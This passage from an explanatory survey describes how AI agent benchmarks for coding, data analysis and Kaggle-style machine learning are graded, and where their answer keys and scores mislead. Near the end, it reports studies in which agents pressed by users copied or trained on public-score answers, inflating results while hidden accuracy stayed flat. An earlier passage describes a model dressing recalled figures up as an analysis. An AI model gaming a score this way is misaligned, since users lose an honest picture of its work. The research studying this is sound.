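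$$\text{mass}(f)=CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)},\qquad \text{erosion}=\frac{\sum_{CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

A program might have one function of 100 lines and complexity 20, plus ten functions of 25 lines and complexity 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 200 out of 300, or 67%. That is close to the average for agents in the study. If a developer split the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion would fall to zero.

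The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

None of the 15 models completed any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% when tests from earlier stages were excluded. Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, with almost identical code for each of seven options.

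Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the projects. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair because the patterns used to measure it target habits seen in agents' code. The claim that agents' code erodes five times faster per step is also somewhat unfair, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit in a real project may change a few lines. The difference in average erosion is harder to attribute to how the comparison was made.

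However, a prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human projects, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Quality started higher but usually still declined from stage to stage. Yet the share of checkpoints that GPT-5.5 passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. If tidier code made later changes easier for the agent, this share should have risen. Either the problems are too short for the benefit to appear, or the erosion and verbosity formulas miss part of what makes code easy to extend. The cleaner code may still help people who read it, but the experiment did not test that.

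### What happens when developers use the tools

Field studies measure the work of people who use AI tools, including the time they spend checking and repairing the output. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers were slower when they were allowed to use AI. The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

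METR took the 18 issues in its 2025 review from this trial, so they provide a rare direct link between a test score and a field result. It has since argued that the unfinished work in passing patches explains part of the slowdown, and says the 2026 review makes the slowdown "slightly less surprising".

This explanation seems incomplete, given METR's own estimates. Its reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of the 15 agent patches, whether or not it had passed the tests. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours, so starting from the agent's patch should have saved time. The repair estimates may be too low, since METR calls them very rough and the original developers did not make them. Repair time also excludes the time developers spend writing prompts, waiting, and understanding code they didn't write. The trial also covered people working with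 AI tools, whereas the agent in the review worked alone.

The trial tested experienced developers on large, mature projects with strict standards. Developers on a small internal tool, where documentation and formatting matter less, might work faster with AI. The models have also improved a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would affect the same developers.

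Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. The gap fits what METR's maintainers saw, because code that needs repair adds to activity before it adds to any release. But the gap could also arise because reviewers can't keep up with the extra code, or because teams put more changes into each release. Releases also depend on decisions about what to build and when to ship it, which coding benchmarks do not cover.

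Neither result can confirm or refute a benchmark score, because developers in the field choose their own tasks, switch tools and correct mistakes as they go. Field studies can show that a rise in scores has not produced an equal rise in output. To find out how much of that gap comes from poor code, researchers would have to follow the same model's patches through review and record how long people spent on each.

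## How answers to data-analysis questions are checked

The graders described so far check code that is meant to be kept. Data-analysis code is often discarded after use, and what matters is the number, table, chart or conclusion it produces. A hidden test can run a repaired function on many inputs, but an analysis usually has one data set and one result, so a wrong method passes if it happens to reach the right number.

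The analyst also makes choices that the question leaves open, such as whether to drop incomplete records and whether to treat an extreme value as an error. Two competent people can choose differently and get different answers, but most graders store only one answer.

### From running the code to reading the conclusion

DS-1000 is closest to ordinary software testing. Each problem asks for a few lines of code using one of seven common Python libraries. The grader runs the code on test inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For example, if the task is to remove duplicate customers from a table and keep each customer's latest record, code that keeps the earliest record fails. This works well because each problem specifies the input and output exactly.

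InfiAgent-DABench checks the final answer, not the code. Each question prescribes an answer format, such as a row count and a median, each with a label and a set number of decimal places. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes et al., 2025) uses a similar method, with questions built from analysts' work at the payments company Adyen. An easy question asks which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023. A hard one asks how a merchant's fees would change if the merchant moved to another business category. For this, the agent has to find the fee rules in a manual, filter more than 100,000 transactions and add up the result. Each question has one correct answer, but the grader allows for differences in formatting, such as "42" and "42.00". Egg and colleagues left out reports and summaries because grading them would require a model as judge.

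Spider 2.0 tests agents on questions about databases. The agent writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the grader compares the table that the query returns with a reference table. Very different queries can pass, including faulty ones. For example, if the question is which five products earned the most last year, and none of the top products had refunds, a query that doesn't subtract refunds still returns the right table.

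Many tasks end in a file instead of a short answer. DA-Code compares the agent's tables and charts with reference versions. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticDataBench*, use five scoring modes:

- **Tables:** numerical columns must agree within a tolerance and other columns exactly.
- **Predictive models:** the grader converts a measure of error, such as the average squared error, to a scale from 0 to 1.
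- **JSON** (a text format for named values): the score is the share of names with the right value, so four correct values out of five earn 0.8.
- **Charts:** the grader compares the underlying numbers and the settings of the plot.
- **Text:** the match can be exact or approximate.

A grader that compares chart settings can mark a correct chart wrong because it follows a different convention. For example, a line chart and a bar chart of the same monthly sales contain the same numbers, and either might suit the reader, but their settings differ.

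BLADE and DiscoveryBench grade reasoning that can't be reduced to a single number. BLADE gives the agent a research question and a data set from a published study. Its grader compares the agent's choices of variables, data transformations and statistical model with choices that experts have accepted as justified, so more than one analysis can earn credit. DiscoveryBench asks for a hypothesis in words, and a language model compares it with a reference hypothesis. If the reference is that income rises with education among women in cities, an agent that finds the link but doesn't specify women in cities gets partial credit.

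ScienceAgentBench checks programs for scientific data analysis in several ways. Each program has to run and save its output, which a script written for the task then compares with the reference program's output, using a measure suited to the field. Rubrics give partial credit for steps such as loading and processing the data, which helps distinguish a program with one late mistake from one that never read the file correctly.

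| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the data | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | Stack Overflow questions | Runs the code on test inputs |
| InfiAgent-DABench | 257 | Data files | Every part of the answer must match |
| DABstep | 450 | Adyen's payment records and manuals | One answer, with allowance for format |
| Spider 2.0 | 632 | Large databases | Compares query results |
| DA-Code | 500 | Public data sets | Compares output files; uses a metric for predictive models |
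| AgenticDataBench | 344 | Ant Group's business data (102 tasks) and public data sets (242) | Five scoring modes |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | Published studies | Compares program outputs; rubrics |
| BLADE | 12 research questions | Published studies | Compares decisions with experts' |
| DiscoveryBench | 264 real tasks, 903 synthetic | Published studies; invented data | A model compares hypotheses |

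### Scores on three of these benchmarks

| Benchmark | Date | Model and harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DABstep, hard questions | Early 2025 | o4-mini, baseline harness | 14.6% |
| DABstep, hard questions | January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DSGym | 37.0% |
| DABstep, easy questions | Early 2025 | GPT-4.1, baseline harness | 80.6% |
| DABstep, easy questions | January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DSGym | 83.3% |
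| InfiAgent-DABench, cleaned | January 2026 | Kimi K2, DSGym | 92.8% |
| AgenticDataBench | July 2026 | Kimi K2.5, Codex | 48.8% |

These were the best results in each test, but none comes from the models released in autumn 2026. The January figures are from *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran several benchmarks in the same harness. The change of harness probably explains little of the gain on DABstep's hard questions, because GPT-4o scored 6.1% in the original test and 7.4% in DSGym.

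Egg and colleagues made DABstep's 378 hard questions from 23 core questions by changing details such as the month or the merchant, so each core question has about 16 versions on average. An agent that misreads one fee rule can fail every version of a question. The variations make lucky guesses less useful, but they give less evidence about the range of questions an agent can answer than 378 separate questions would.

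Nie and colleagues also showed how much training on similar material can help. They generated 2,000 training examples, starting from a sample of DABstep and a second benchmark, and trained a small 4-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on DABstep's hard questions rose from 2.9% to 33.1%, above GPT-5's 28.3%. The model also improved from 6.7% to 21.1% on biology questions outside its training material, so it learned some general skill. But agents wrote the training questions while exploring the benchmarks' own data sets, so familiarity with DABstep's tables and manuals may explain part of the larger gain.

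InfiAgent-DABench can no longer rank strong models. GPT-4o scored 92.3% on the cleaned version and the newer GPT-5.1, at high reasoning effort, 89.5%.

A model's score on AgenticDataBench can vary widely with the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 46.6% in Claude Code and 31.6% in Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution. These averages include partial credit, so they are not pass rates.

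### How close is close enough

A numerical answer rarely matches the reference to the last digit, so graders set a tolerance. If *a* is the agent's number and *r* is the reference, the grader can allow a fixed distance or a share of the reference:

$$|a-r|\le\delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad |a-r|\le\varepsilon\,|r|$$

Neither rule suits every quantity. With δ = 0.01, an answer rounded to the nearest euro fails when the reference total is €1,234,567.89, but any p-value from 0.039 to 0.059 passes when the reference is 0.049. Researchers often call a result significant when its p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect, is below 0.05, so the grader would accept answers that lead to opposite conclusions. With ε = 1%, the total could be wrong by more than €12,000, while the p-value would have to be within 0.0005 of the reference.

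To deal with this, AgenticDataBench's experts design an evaluation function for each task, so the tolerance can fit the quantity but depends on the expert's judgement. Mistakes in such rules can also stay hidden for a long time. Tu and colleagues point out that nobody may notice a comparison is too strict until an agent submits correct results in a different order.

### Two ways to fill in a missing age

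Consider a passenger list in which some ages and cabin numbers are missing. The analyst must delete every row without a cabin number and replace each missing age with the median, the middle value. Six invented rows are enough to show the problem:

| Passenger | Age | Cabin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | missing |
| 2 | 24 | missing |
| 3 | 28 | C12 |
| 4 | 36 | B5 |
| 5 | 50 | A7 |
| 6 | missing | D3 |

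An analyst who deletes rows first keeps passengers 3 to 6. Their known ages are 28, 36 and 50, so passenger 6 gets the median, 36. An analyst who calculates the median first uses all five known ages and gives passenger 6 an age of 28. Both end with four rows, but the average age is 37.5 in the first table and 35.5 in the second. Deleting first makes the filled-in age more like those of the remaining passengers, while calculating first uses more of the data.

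InfiAgent-DABench contains a real question of this kind, and the invented rows give the same two medians. The question prescribes both steps and tells the agent to use "the median age of all passengers". Qwen3-Coder answered 204 rows and a median of 28. The key is 204 and 36, and no sensible tolerance would accept 28 for 36. The answer failed, and the correct row count received no credit because every part has to match. Nie and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow instructions because the deletion comes first. The question does mention the deletion first, but the phrase "all passengers" supports the agent's reading at least as well.

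The benchmark's builders could fix this question by stating the order of the steps. They could also store both answers, but this becomes impractical as the choices multiply. Five independent choices with two options each can produce up to 32 answers, and a longer list of accepted answers makes a wrong analysis more likely to match one by accident.

Clear wording doesn't always produce a useful answer key either. Another question in the set is about which variable correlates most strongly with countries' happiness scores. The key is happiness rank, which is just the scores in order. Claude Sonnet 4 left the rank out for that reason, answered economic output per person and failed. The key follows the wording, since the question covers all other numerical variables, but a researcher trying to explain happiness would probably prefer the agent's answer.

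### When the answer key is wrong or hides a choice

Some faults are simple mistakes in the questions or answer keys. Nie and colleagues found an InfiAgent-DABench question that required both a p-value and a judgment of whether the result was significant, but the answer key contained only the judgment. In QRData, a set of statistics and causal-reasoning questions, one multiple-choice question listed the same option twice.

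Answer keys for database questions have been especially unreliable. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit of BIRD Mini-Dev, which has 498 distinct questions, and Spider 2.0-Snow, a variant of Spider 2.0 with 547. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model helped look for errors. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, report that the error rates in these sets can exceed 50%. Reference queries are public for only 121 of the 547 Spider 2.0-Snow questions, so outsiders can't inspect the reasoning behind the other answers.

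Zanoli and colleagues did their own audit of ELT-Bench, which tests agents on longer tasks. In each task, the agent must copy data from several sources into a cloud database (extract and load), then reshape it into tables for analysis (transform). The 100 tasks require 203 such tables, and a table passes only if all its columns match the answer key. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had gotten about 1% of the tables right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the same harness, SWE-Agent, got 22.7% right, or 46 tables.

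Most failed tables were partly right. Among the tasks where the agent produced output, about 70% of columns matched. Zanoli and colleagues examined the 660 columns that didn't match. For each one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a query that would reproduce the answer key, and a data engineer then reviewed its report and assigned a cause for the mismatch.

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
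|---|---|---|
| Agent's error | 442 | 67.0% |
| Correct answer that the grader rejected | 156 | 23.6% |
| Ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% |
| Key that no reasonable query could reproduce | 30 | 4.5% |

The rejected answers often differed from the key only in form. One column was supposed to contain each country's GNP growth rate. For Aruba, the agent wrote 0.0441, while the key had 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. All 178 values in the column differed by a factor of 100, so none matched.

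One of the stranger answer keys was for a column meant to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a website. Its values fit only if "most influential" means having a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranks 306th, while users with scores above 87,000 count as not influential. Zanoli and colleagues tried five other, more natural definitions, such as the highest reputation or the most posts, and none produced the key's values.

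To repair the benchmark, they made the grader accept equivalent formats and removed the 30 columns with unreliable keys. The same agent's score rose to 32.5%, or 66 tables. Most of the gain came from the new format rules, which on their own added 15 tables, compared with 4 for removing the columns. The audit attributed a third of the mismatches to the benchmark, but the gain was modest because 55 of the 81 failed tasks it covered also contained errors by the agent.

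Accepting more formats could let errors through, since a grader that treats 0.0441 and 4.41 as equal may also accept an answer that is wrong by a factor of 100. To check for this, three engineers labelled 20 of the newly accepted columns without knowing how either grader had marked them, and judged all 20 correct.

The 33% figure depends more on judgement. Three annotators agreed on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault in 94.7% of a sample, but they worked from reports the model had written. Their agreement shows that people apply the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that every report was right.

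Zanoli and colleagues removed the 30 faulty columns instead of correcting them because experts disagreed too often to establish reliable answers. Three data engineers independently wrote queries for those columns from the task description and source data. Pairs of engineers agreed on an average of only 58% of the columns, and for six columns all three got different results. These were the benchmark's worst cases, so analysts would agree more often on ordinary questions.

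The benchmark kept the 32 ambiguous columns. One column required counting the matches a football team won "in the 2010 season", which could mean 2009/10, 2010/11 or the calendar year. The agent chose 2009/10, but the answer key used 2010/11. Zanoli and colleagues argue that agents should be able to handle unclear requirements. That is reasonable, but this agent had nobody to ask, so a grader that accepts only one interpretation mostly rewards lucky guesses.

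These faults survived earlier checks. *ELT-Bench* (2025) reports that its builders ran every pipeline by hand and corrected the discrepancies they found. Tu and colleagues suggest that such checks miss ambiguity because builders get used to their own solution and stop noticing the choices they made in it.

Having a second expert solve each question independently is a stronger check, though experts can share the same habits. Nie and colleagues kept a question in DSBio, their set of 90 biology questions, only when a second expert, working from the prompt and data, reached the same answer. One question asks how far gene activity in blood cells differs from that in lung cells, but the data set has no cells labelled as blood. The experts substituted spleen cells and got 0.0668. An agent substituted lymph-node cells, got 0.1761 and failed. Spleen is a common substitute in the field, so the agent's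 choice may well have been worse, but the question gave no sign that a substitute was needed.

### Answering without opening the data

A question about a data file should be impossible to answer without the file. Nie and colleagues tested this by giving five leading models the questions from three benchmarks without the data files. Average accuracy fell by 86.8% on InfiAgent-DABench, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. If these are relative falls, as the paper's wording suggests, the models kept about 13%, 56% and 60% of their usual accuracy.

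A model can answer some QRData questions without using the data. One question is whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical, which a model can guess from the name. Another is whether migraine patients more often became pain-free within 24 hours after real acupuncture or in the control group. One model recognised this as a textbook example and recalled that 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group became pain-free. It then wrote a short program that divided the remembered numbers, so its transcript looked like an analysis.

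Nie and colleagues removed a question if at least three of the five models answered it correctly without the data. On QRData, this lowered every tested model's score, by up to about 21% in relative terms, and small open models lost the most. Some of that drop is automatic because the filter deletes questions that models find easy.

The filter can also delete good questions by chance. If five models guess independently among three options, at least three of them will be right 21% of the time:

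$$\binom{5}{3}\left(\tfrac13\right)^3\left(\tfrac23\right)^2+\binom{5}{4}\left(\tfrac13\right)^4\left(\tfrac23\right)+\left(\tfrac13\right)^5=\tfrac{51}{243}\approx 0.21$$

Real models don't guess independently, so the true rate will differ. Guessing also helps much less on InfiAgent-DABench because many of its answers are exact numbers, which probably explains why its scores fell sharply without the data.

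DiscoveryBench takes its reference hypotheses from published research, so a model may already know a finding or judge it likely from general knowledge, without analyzing the data. Partial credit for roughly correct hypotheses makes it easier to score this way. A score on such a benchmark is more informative next to the same model's score without the data, because the difference shows how much the analysis contributed.

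### Choosing the question, collecting the data and asking for help

Every benchmark in this section gives the agent a question. Testini and colleagues count DiscoveryBench among the few evaluations that emphasize open-ended work, but even it gives the agent a goal along with the data.

Agents also don't collect the data. ELT-Bench comes closest, because the agent has to connect to databases, online services and files and copy their contents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this correctly in 96 of the 100 tasks. But the builders chose the sources, so the agent never had to decide whether the data could answer the question. In the DSBio example, an analyst might have looked for a data set that contained blood cells, but the agent could only choose a substitute.

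Many benchmarks involve data cleaning, but they often specify how to do it, as in the passenger question, or grade only the final number. An agent therefore gets little credit for noticing a problem, choosing a sensible fix and explaining it.

Evaluations also vary little in how much a person is involved. In most, a person either directs every step or leaves the agent entirely alone. Fewer have a person approve each step the agent proposes or review only the finished work. Testini and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure both the quality of the result and the human effort behind it, and they cite a general agent benchmark on which commercial models needed a median of 2.4 corrections per task. A data-analysis benchmark could count an agent's questions in the same way. In the football task, one question about the meaning of "2010 season" would have settled the matter.

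## How machine-learning competitions are turned into benchmarks

In the data-analysis benchmarks, the answer key comes from someone's analysis, which another analyst can dispute. Prediction tasks mostly avoid this problem. If the task is to predict which customers will leave a bank, the key is a record of who left, and the grader only has to measure how close the predictions came. Kaggle, a website that has hosted thousands of prediction contests, gives benchmark builders a large supply of such tasks, along with the scores people achieved on them.

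### Public and private scores

The organiser of a Kaggle competition publishes training data that includes the outcomes, test data that leaves them out, and a metric. A common metric is AUC. In a competition to predict which customers will leave, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random customer who left above a random customer who stayed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Competitors train models and upload their predictions for the test data.

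Kaggle usually divides the test data into two parts. During the contest, it scores each submission on one part and shows the result on a public leaderboard. When the contest closes, it scores the submissions on the other part, and this private score decides the final ranking.

The private score is needed because competitors can often submit up to five times a day and keep whatever scores best. Suppose a competitor makes 100 submissions, each with a true accuracy of 81%, and the public part contains 200 cases. Chance alone gives each public score a standard deviation of

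$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81\times 0.19}{200}}\approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. If the submissions make independent errors, the best of the 100 will score about 88% on average, yet it will fall back to about 81% on the private part. Real submissions resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller. This is overfitting to a visible score, and it needs no cheating.

### Rebuilding 75 contests

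*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. Excluding those run by community members left 586. At least two machine-learning engineers screened each of the 75 competitions in the final set, looking for clear descriptions, metrics they could compute themselves, and training and test data drawn from the same distribution. These competitions had offered an average of about $26,000 in prizes. Their tasks include predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade and finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

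The engineers rated 22 contests as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. They rated 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high. Seven more contests are for developing agents, so that developers don't need to tune their agents on the 75.

Kaggle often keeps the test outcomes secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues divided the public training data into new training and test sets, usually holding back 10% for testing. One exception was a contest on New York taxi fares, where a 10% test set would have been more than 100 times larger than the original, so they kept the original size. They also rewrote each contest's scoring code to run locally.

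The agent gets the contest description, the data and a machine with one GPU, and has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It can check the file's format at any time, but not its score. The predictions must come from a model that the agent trains or runs, not from the agent's own guesses. The grader scores the file and finds where that score would have placed on the contest's private leaderboard.

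### How many teams an agent must beat

MLE-bench applies Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on the number of teams:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

In a competition with 1,200 teams, the top 120 earn at least bronze and the top 60 at least silver. Gold goes to the top 12 (10 places plus one for every full 500 teams). The headline score is the share of attempts that win any medal, so a bronze counts as much as a gold.

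The rules are meant to make a medal equally impressive in every contest, but they do so only roughly. Bronze requires finishing in the top 40% in a contest with 250 teams, but in the top 10% in one with 1,000. *MLE-World* (2026) found that more than half of the golds its agents won across 17 contests came from a single contest with only 50 teams, where fifth place earns gold. The agents won gold in only four other contests, where it required beating about 99% of entries or matching the best score. *MLE-World* therefore uses the leaderboard percentile as its main measure, since it also reflects progress that falls short of a medal.

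### Why a medal is not the same as having competed

An MLE-bench medal means that the agent's score would have earned that medal on the competition's original leaderboard. The agent and the human teams often had different test data, which matters most where scores are close together. In a May 2022 contest with 1,152 teams, gold required an AUC of 0.9982. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that raised its AUC there from 0.987 to 0.995 and still missed gold. OpenAI's *mle bench*, the benchmark's public code and leaderboard, lists this contest among three where the top and median scores differ very little, so a slightly easier test set could move an agent up many places.

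Small test sets also make placements unreliable. For a contest on finding structures in kidney tissue, only eight training samples were public, and the rebuilt test set contains three samples.

Agents also have newer methods than the human teams had. One contest, on detecting whale calls, dates from 2013, before the creation of PyTorch, now a standard library for building neural networks. The human teams' scores are fixed, so those teams cannot respond to a strong new entry. MLE-bench also awards medals in contests where Kaggle gave none.

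Other differences favour the human teams, which often had weeks or months to work, a public score to guide them and, where MLE-bench holds back part of the training data, more examples to learn from. Chan and colleagues checked that sample and gold-level submissions scored consistently on the new test sets, so the comparison is reasonable on average, though less reliable for a single contest.

### The results from 2024

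The best agent in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o did so in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with the harness from MLAgentBench. AIDE was built for Kaggle contests and kept asking the model to improve its solution. The other two are general-purpose harnesses, and their agents tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. Even with AIDE, only 55% of GPT-4o's attempts produced a valid submission, partly because the agent did not always use the format check.

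Chan and colleagues then varied the resources. On pass@8, which counts a success if any of eight attempts earns a medal, o1-preview scored 34.1%, about twice its single-attempt rate. This overstates what one entrant could do, because the grader picks out the winning attempt afterwards. With 100 hours instead of 24, GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Most of its medals came early in the run, and the total sometimes fell because AIDE chose the wrong solution as its best. A second GPU made no clear difference, and Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use it in the logs they read.

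The MLE-bench paper tested whether GPT-4o benefited from having seen the contests in training. It measured how well the model could predict the text of each contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, where winners often explain their methods. Familiarity with these texts did not correlate with the model's score. Rewriting all 75 contest descriptions to hide which contests they came from also barely changed the medal rate (8.4%, compared with 8.5%). This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was not simply recalling solutions to contests it recognised. It does not rule out a general benefit from having read many winning solutions, and it does not apply to later models.

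### What raised the scores

The official leaderboard's latest entry dates from February 2026. This selection leaves out entries marked for using leaked answers:

| Date | Harness | Model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
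| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 52.0% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 61.3% |

Better models explain part of the rise in scores. R&D-Agent gained about 13 points when it switched from o1-preview to GPT-5, despite having half the time, although its developers may also have improved the harness. Changes to the harness were at least as important. Famou-Agent gained 16 points in under three months with the same model. PiEvolve gained nine points from having twice as much time.

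Some of the gain from harnesses may be overfitting. A team that tries several designs on the 75 contests and publishes the best one is using the benchmark as a public leaderboard. MLE-bench has no separate set of contests to serve as the private leaderboard.

Two marked entries score higher than the unmarked leaders. Disarray, which combines several models, reached 77.8%, and LoongFlow reached 62.7%. OpenAI lists four contests whose files reveal answers. In one, agents predict whether an online request for a free pizza will succeed, and the data include a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza. If Disarray benefited from leaks only in these four contests, the leaks account for at most 5.3 percentage points of its score. The mark depends on what developers report, so an unmarked agent may also have used a leak. OpenAI has postponed fixing the leaks until a second version of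 the benchmark, to keep existing scores comparable.

Papers from later in 2026 report higher scores, under varying conditions. *Pro² Agent* (November 2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 contests (76.0%), with 48 hours per contest. Its comparison table lists *ScienceFlow* (2026) at 70.2% with 24 hours per contest. ScienceFlow's own paper also reports a pass@3 score of 72.0%. *Praxist* (2026) ran each contest once and notes that its medal rates therefore include no estimate of variation between runs.

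A full run takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so many teams use only the 22 low-complexity contests, known as MLE-bench Lite. Scores on Lite are much higher. MLEvolve, for example, scores 80.3% on Lite and 61.3% overall. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports 77.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that is a Lite score, so it does not show that this agent is better than Pro² Agent.

High medal rates do not carry over to every kind of contest. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested the AIDE, R&D-Agent and ML-Master harnesses on medical-imaging challenges, using models that included GPT-5. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile among human experts. Nie and colleagues found that on the harder half of a set of recent Kaggle contests, over 60% of submissions were valid but almost none won a medal. The agents often stopped once they had a solution that ran.

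### TML-bench: smaller contests and repeated runs

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gives up variety for cheap, repeatable tests. It uses four recent Kaggle contests, all with tabular data, including one on bank customers who leave and one on visitor numbers for shops. Pinchuk tested ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) in one harness, Kilo Code, with time limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. The full set costs about $10 to run.

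The harness scores each submission on private holdout data, whose outcomes it keeps outside the agent's workspace. Agents have no internet access. The earliest contest began in late October 2025, after every tested model's training data ended, so the models cannot have learned from discussions of the contests.

The score for each contest and time limit is the median of the first five successful runs, so a single lucky run cannot raise a model's position, as it can when people report the best of several attempts. But failed runs do not count, so a model that often submits nothing can still rank well. Pinchuk reports success rates separately.

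MiniMax-M2.1 came first in all four contests when each model was judged at its best time limit in each contest. Many of the differences were tiny. In one contest, many models' median errors at 20 minutes were within a few ten-thousandths of each other. To combine the contests, Pinchuk gives the best model 1 and the worst 0 for each contest and time limit, so a model's score depends on which other models took part.

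More time helped on average, but only 23 of the 40 model-contest pairs improved or held steady at each longer limit. The 20-minute runs also had different instructions, which recommended a particular method, so the gain cannot be attributed to time alone. TML-bench has no medals, so it can rank the ten models but not compare them with people.

### Pressing an agent to raise its score

Standard MLE-bench hides the test score from agents, but some studies that use its tasks reveal it. Tam and colleagues compared three harnesses on MLE-bench Lite, all running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent made 100 attempts, saw its score from the benchmark's grader after every one, and was credited with the best. Their own harness won medals in 72.7% of the contests. The comparison between harnesses is fair because all three had the same advantage, but the 72.7% is not comparable to ordinary Lite scores because some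 of it may come from selecting the best of 100 graded attempts.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied what agents do when they have access to the answers used to compute their public score. In the first experiment, the agent had 600 training examples from census data and a file of 200 more, with answers, for measuring its public score. Another 200 examples stayed hidden. In each round, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 five times each, and in all ten runs the agent used the public answers as a shortcut within ten rounds. The public score reached 100%, while accuracy on the hidden examples stayed near 81%.

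AgentPressureBench extends this setup to 34 tasks based on Kaggle data, covering tables, text and images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. Of the 1,326 runs, 403 (30%) contained at least one exploit, and exploits occurred in every task. Agents most often copied the answers directly into their predictions. The second most common method was training the model on the answers. GPT models exploited the public score in 61.0% of runs, Claude models in 27.3%, and Llama models almost never.

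Agents with better private scores tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the 13 agents after five rounds. Some of this correlation reflects the gap between older, weaker models and the newer GPT and Claude ones, so it doesn't show that every gain in skill brings more cheating. Exploiting also limited the agents' progress. Many GPT runs reached a perfect public score early and stopped, with little improvement to the underlying model.

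Chen and colleagues count training on the public answers as exploitation. The public score then no longer measures how the model will do on new data, so a user who watches only that score would be misled. An engineer might reasonably object that the extra labelled examples can make the final model better. Copying the answers can't be defended this way, because it doesn't improve the model.

GPT-5.4, one of the agents under test, also classified runs as exploitative or not. In the first experiment, people checked the runs it flagged and confirmed that all of them were exploitative.

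Under stronger pressure from the user, agents first exploited the score after about 4 rounds on average instead of 20. In a separate test, explicitly telling the agent not to exploit the score cut the rate of exploitation from 100% to 8.3%. A user can easily add such an instruction, but it is safer for a benchmark to keep the answers out of the agent's environment.

### What the competition format gives the agent

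A competition organiser has already done much of the work before an agent starts, including cleaning and documenting the data. MLE-bench uses contests whose training and test data come from the same distribution, so the agent rarely has to notice changes such as customers behaving differently from one year to the next. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research may lack a clear problem statement, and that finding the data and the metric is part of the job.

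The organiser has also chosen the metric. In the bank contest, a high AUC means the model ranks customers well by their risk of leaving. The bank would still have to decide how many to contact and whether keeping them is worth the cost.

Fast feedback suits agents especially well. Even without the test score, an agent can set aside part of the training data and measure each new idea on it within minutes or hours. Harnesses such as AIDE use this feedback to generate many solutions and develop the promising ones. When Tam and colleagues let an agent see the real test score, it closed on average about 42% of the gap between a do-nothing submission and gold in the first 50 attempts, and about another 3% in the next 50.

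The leaderboard also shows that a good solution exists. An agent with a poor score can safely assume it should keep working, because people have done better with similar data. An analyst with a new data set may be looking for a pattern that isn't there, and has to decide when to stop.

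## How runs are turned into a single score

An agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so many benchmarks run each task several times. The method for combining the attempts into one score can change which agent ranks first.

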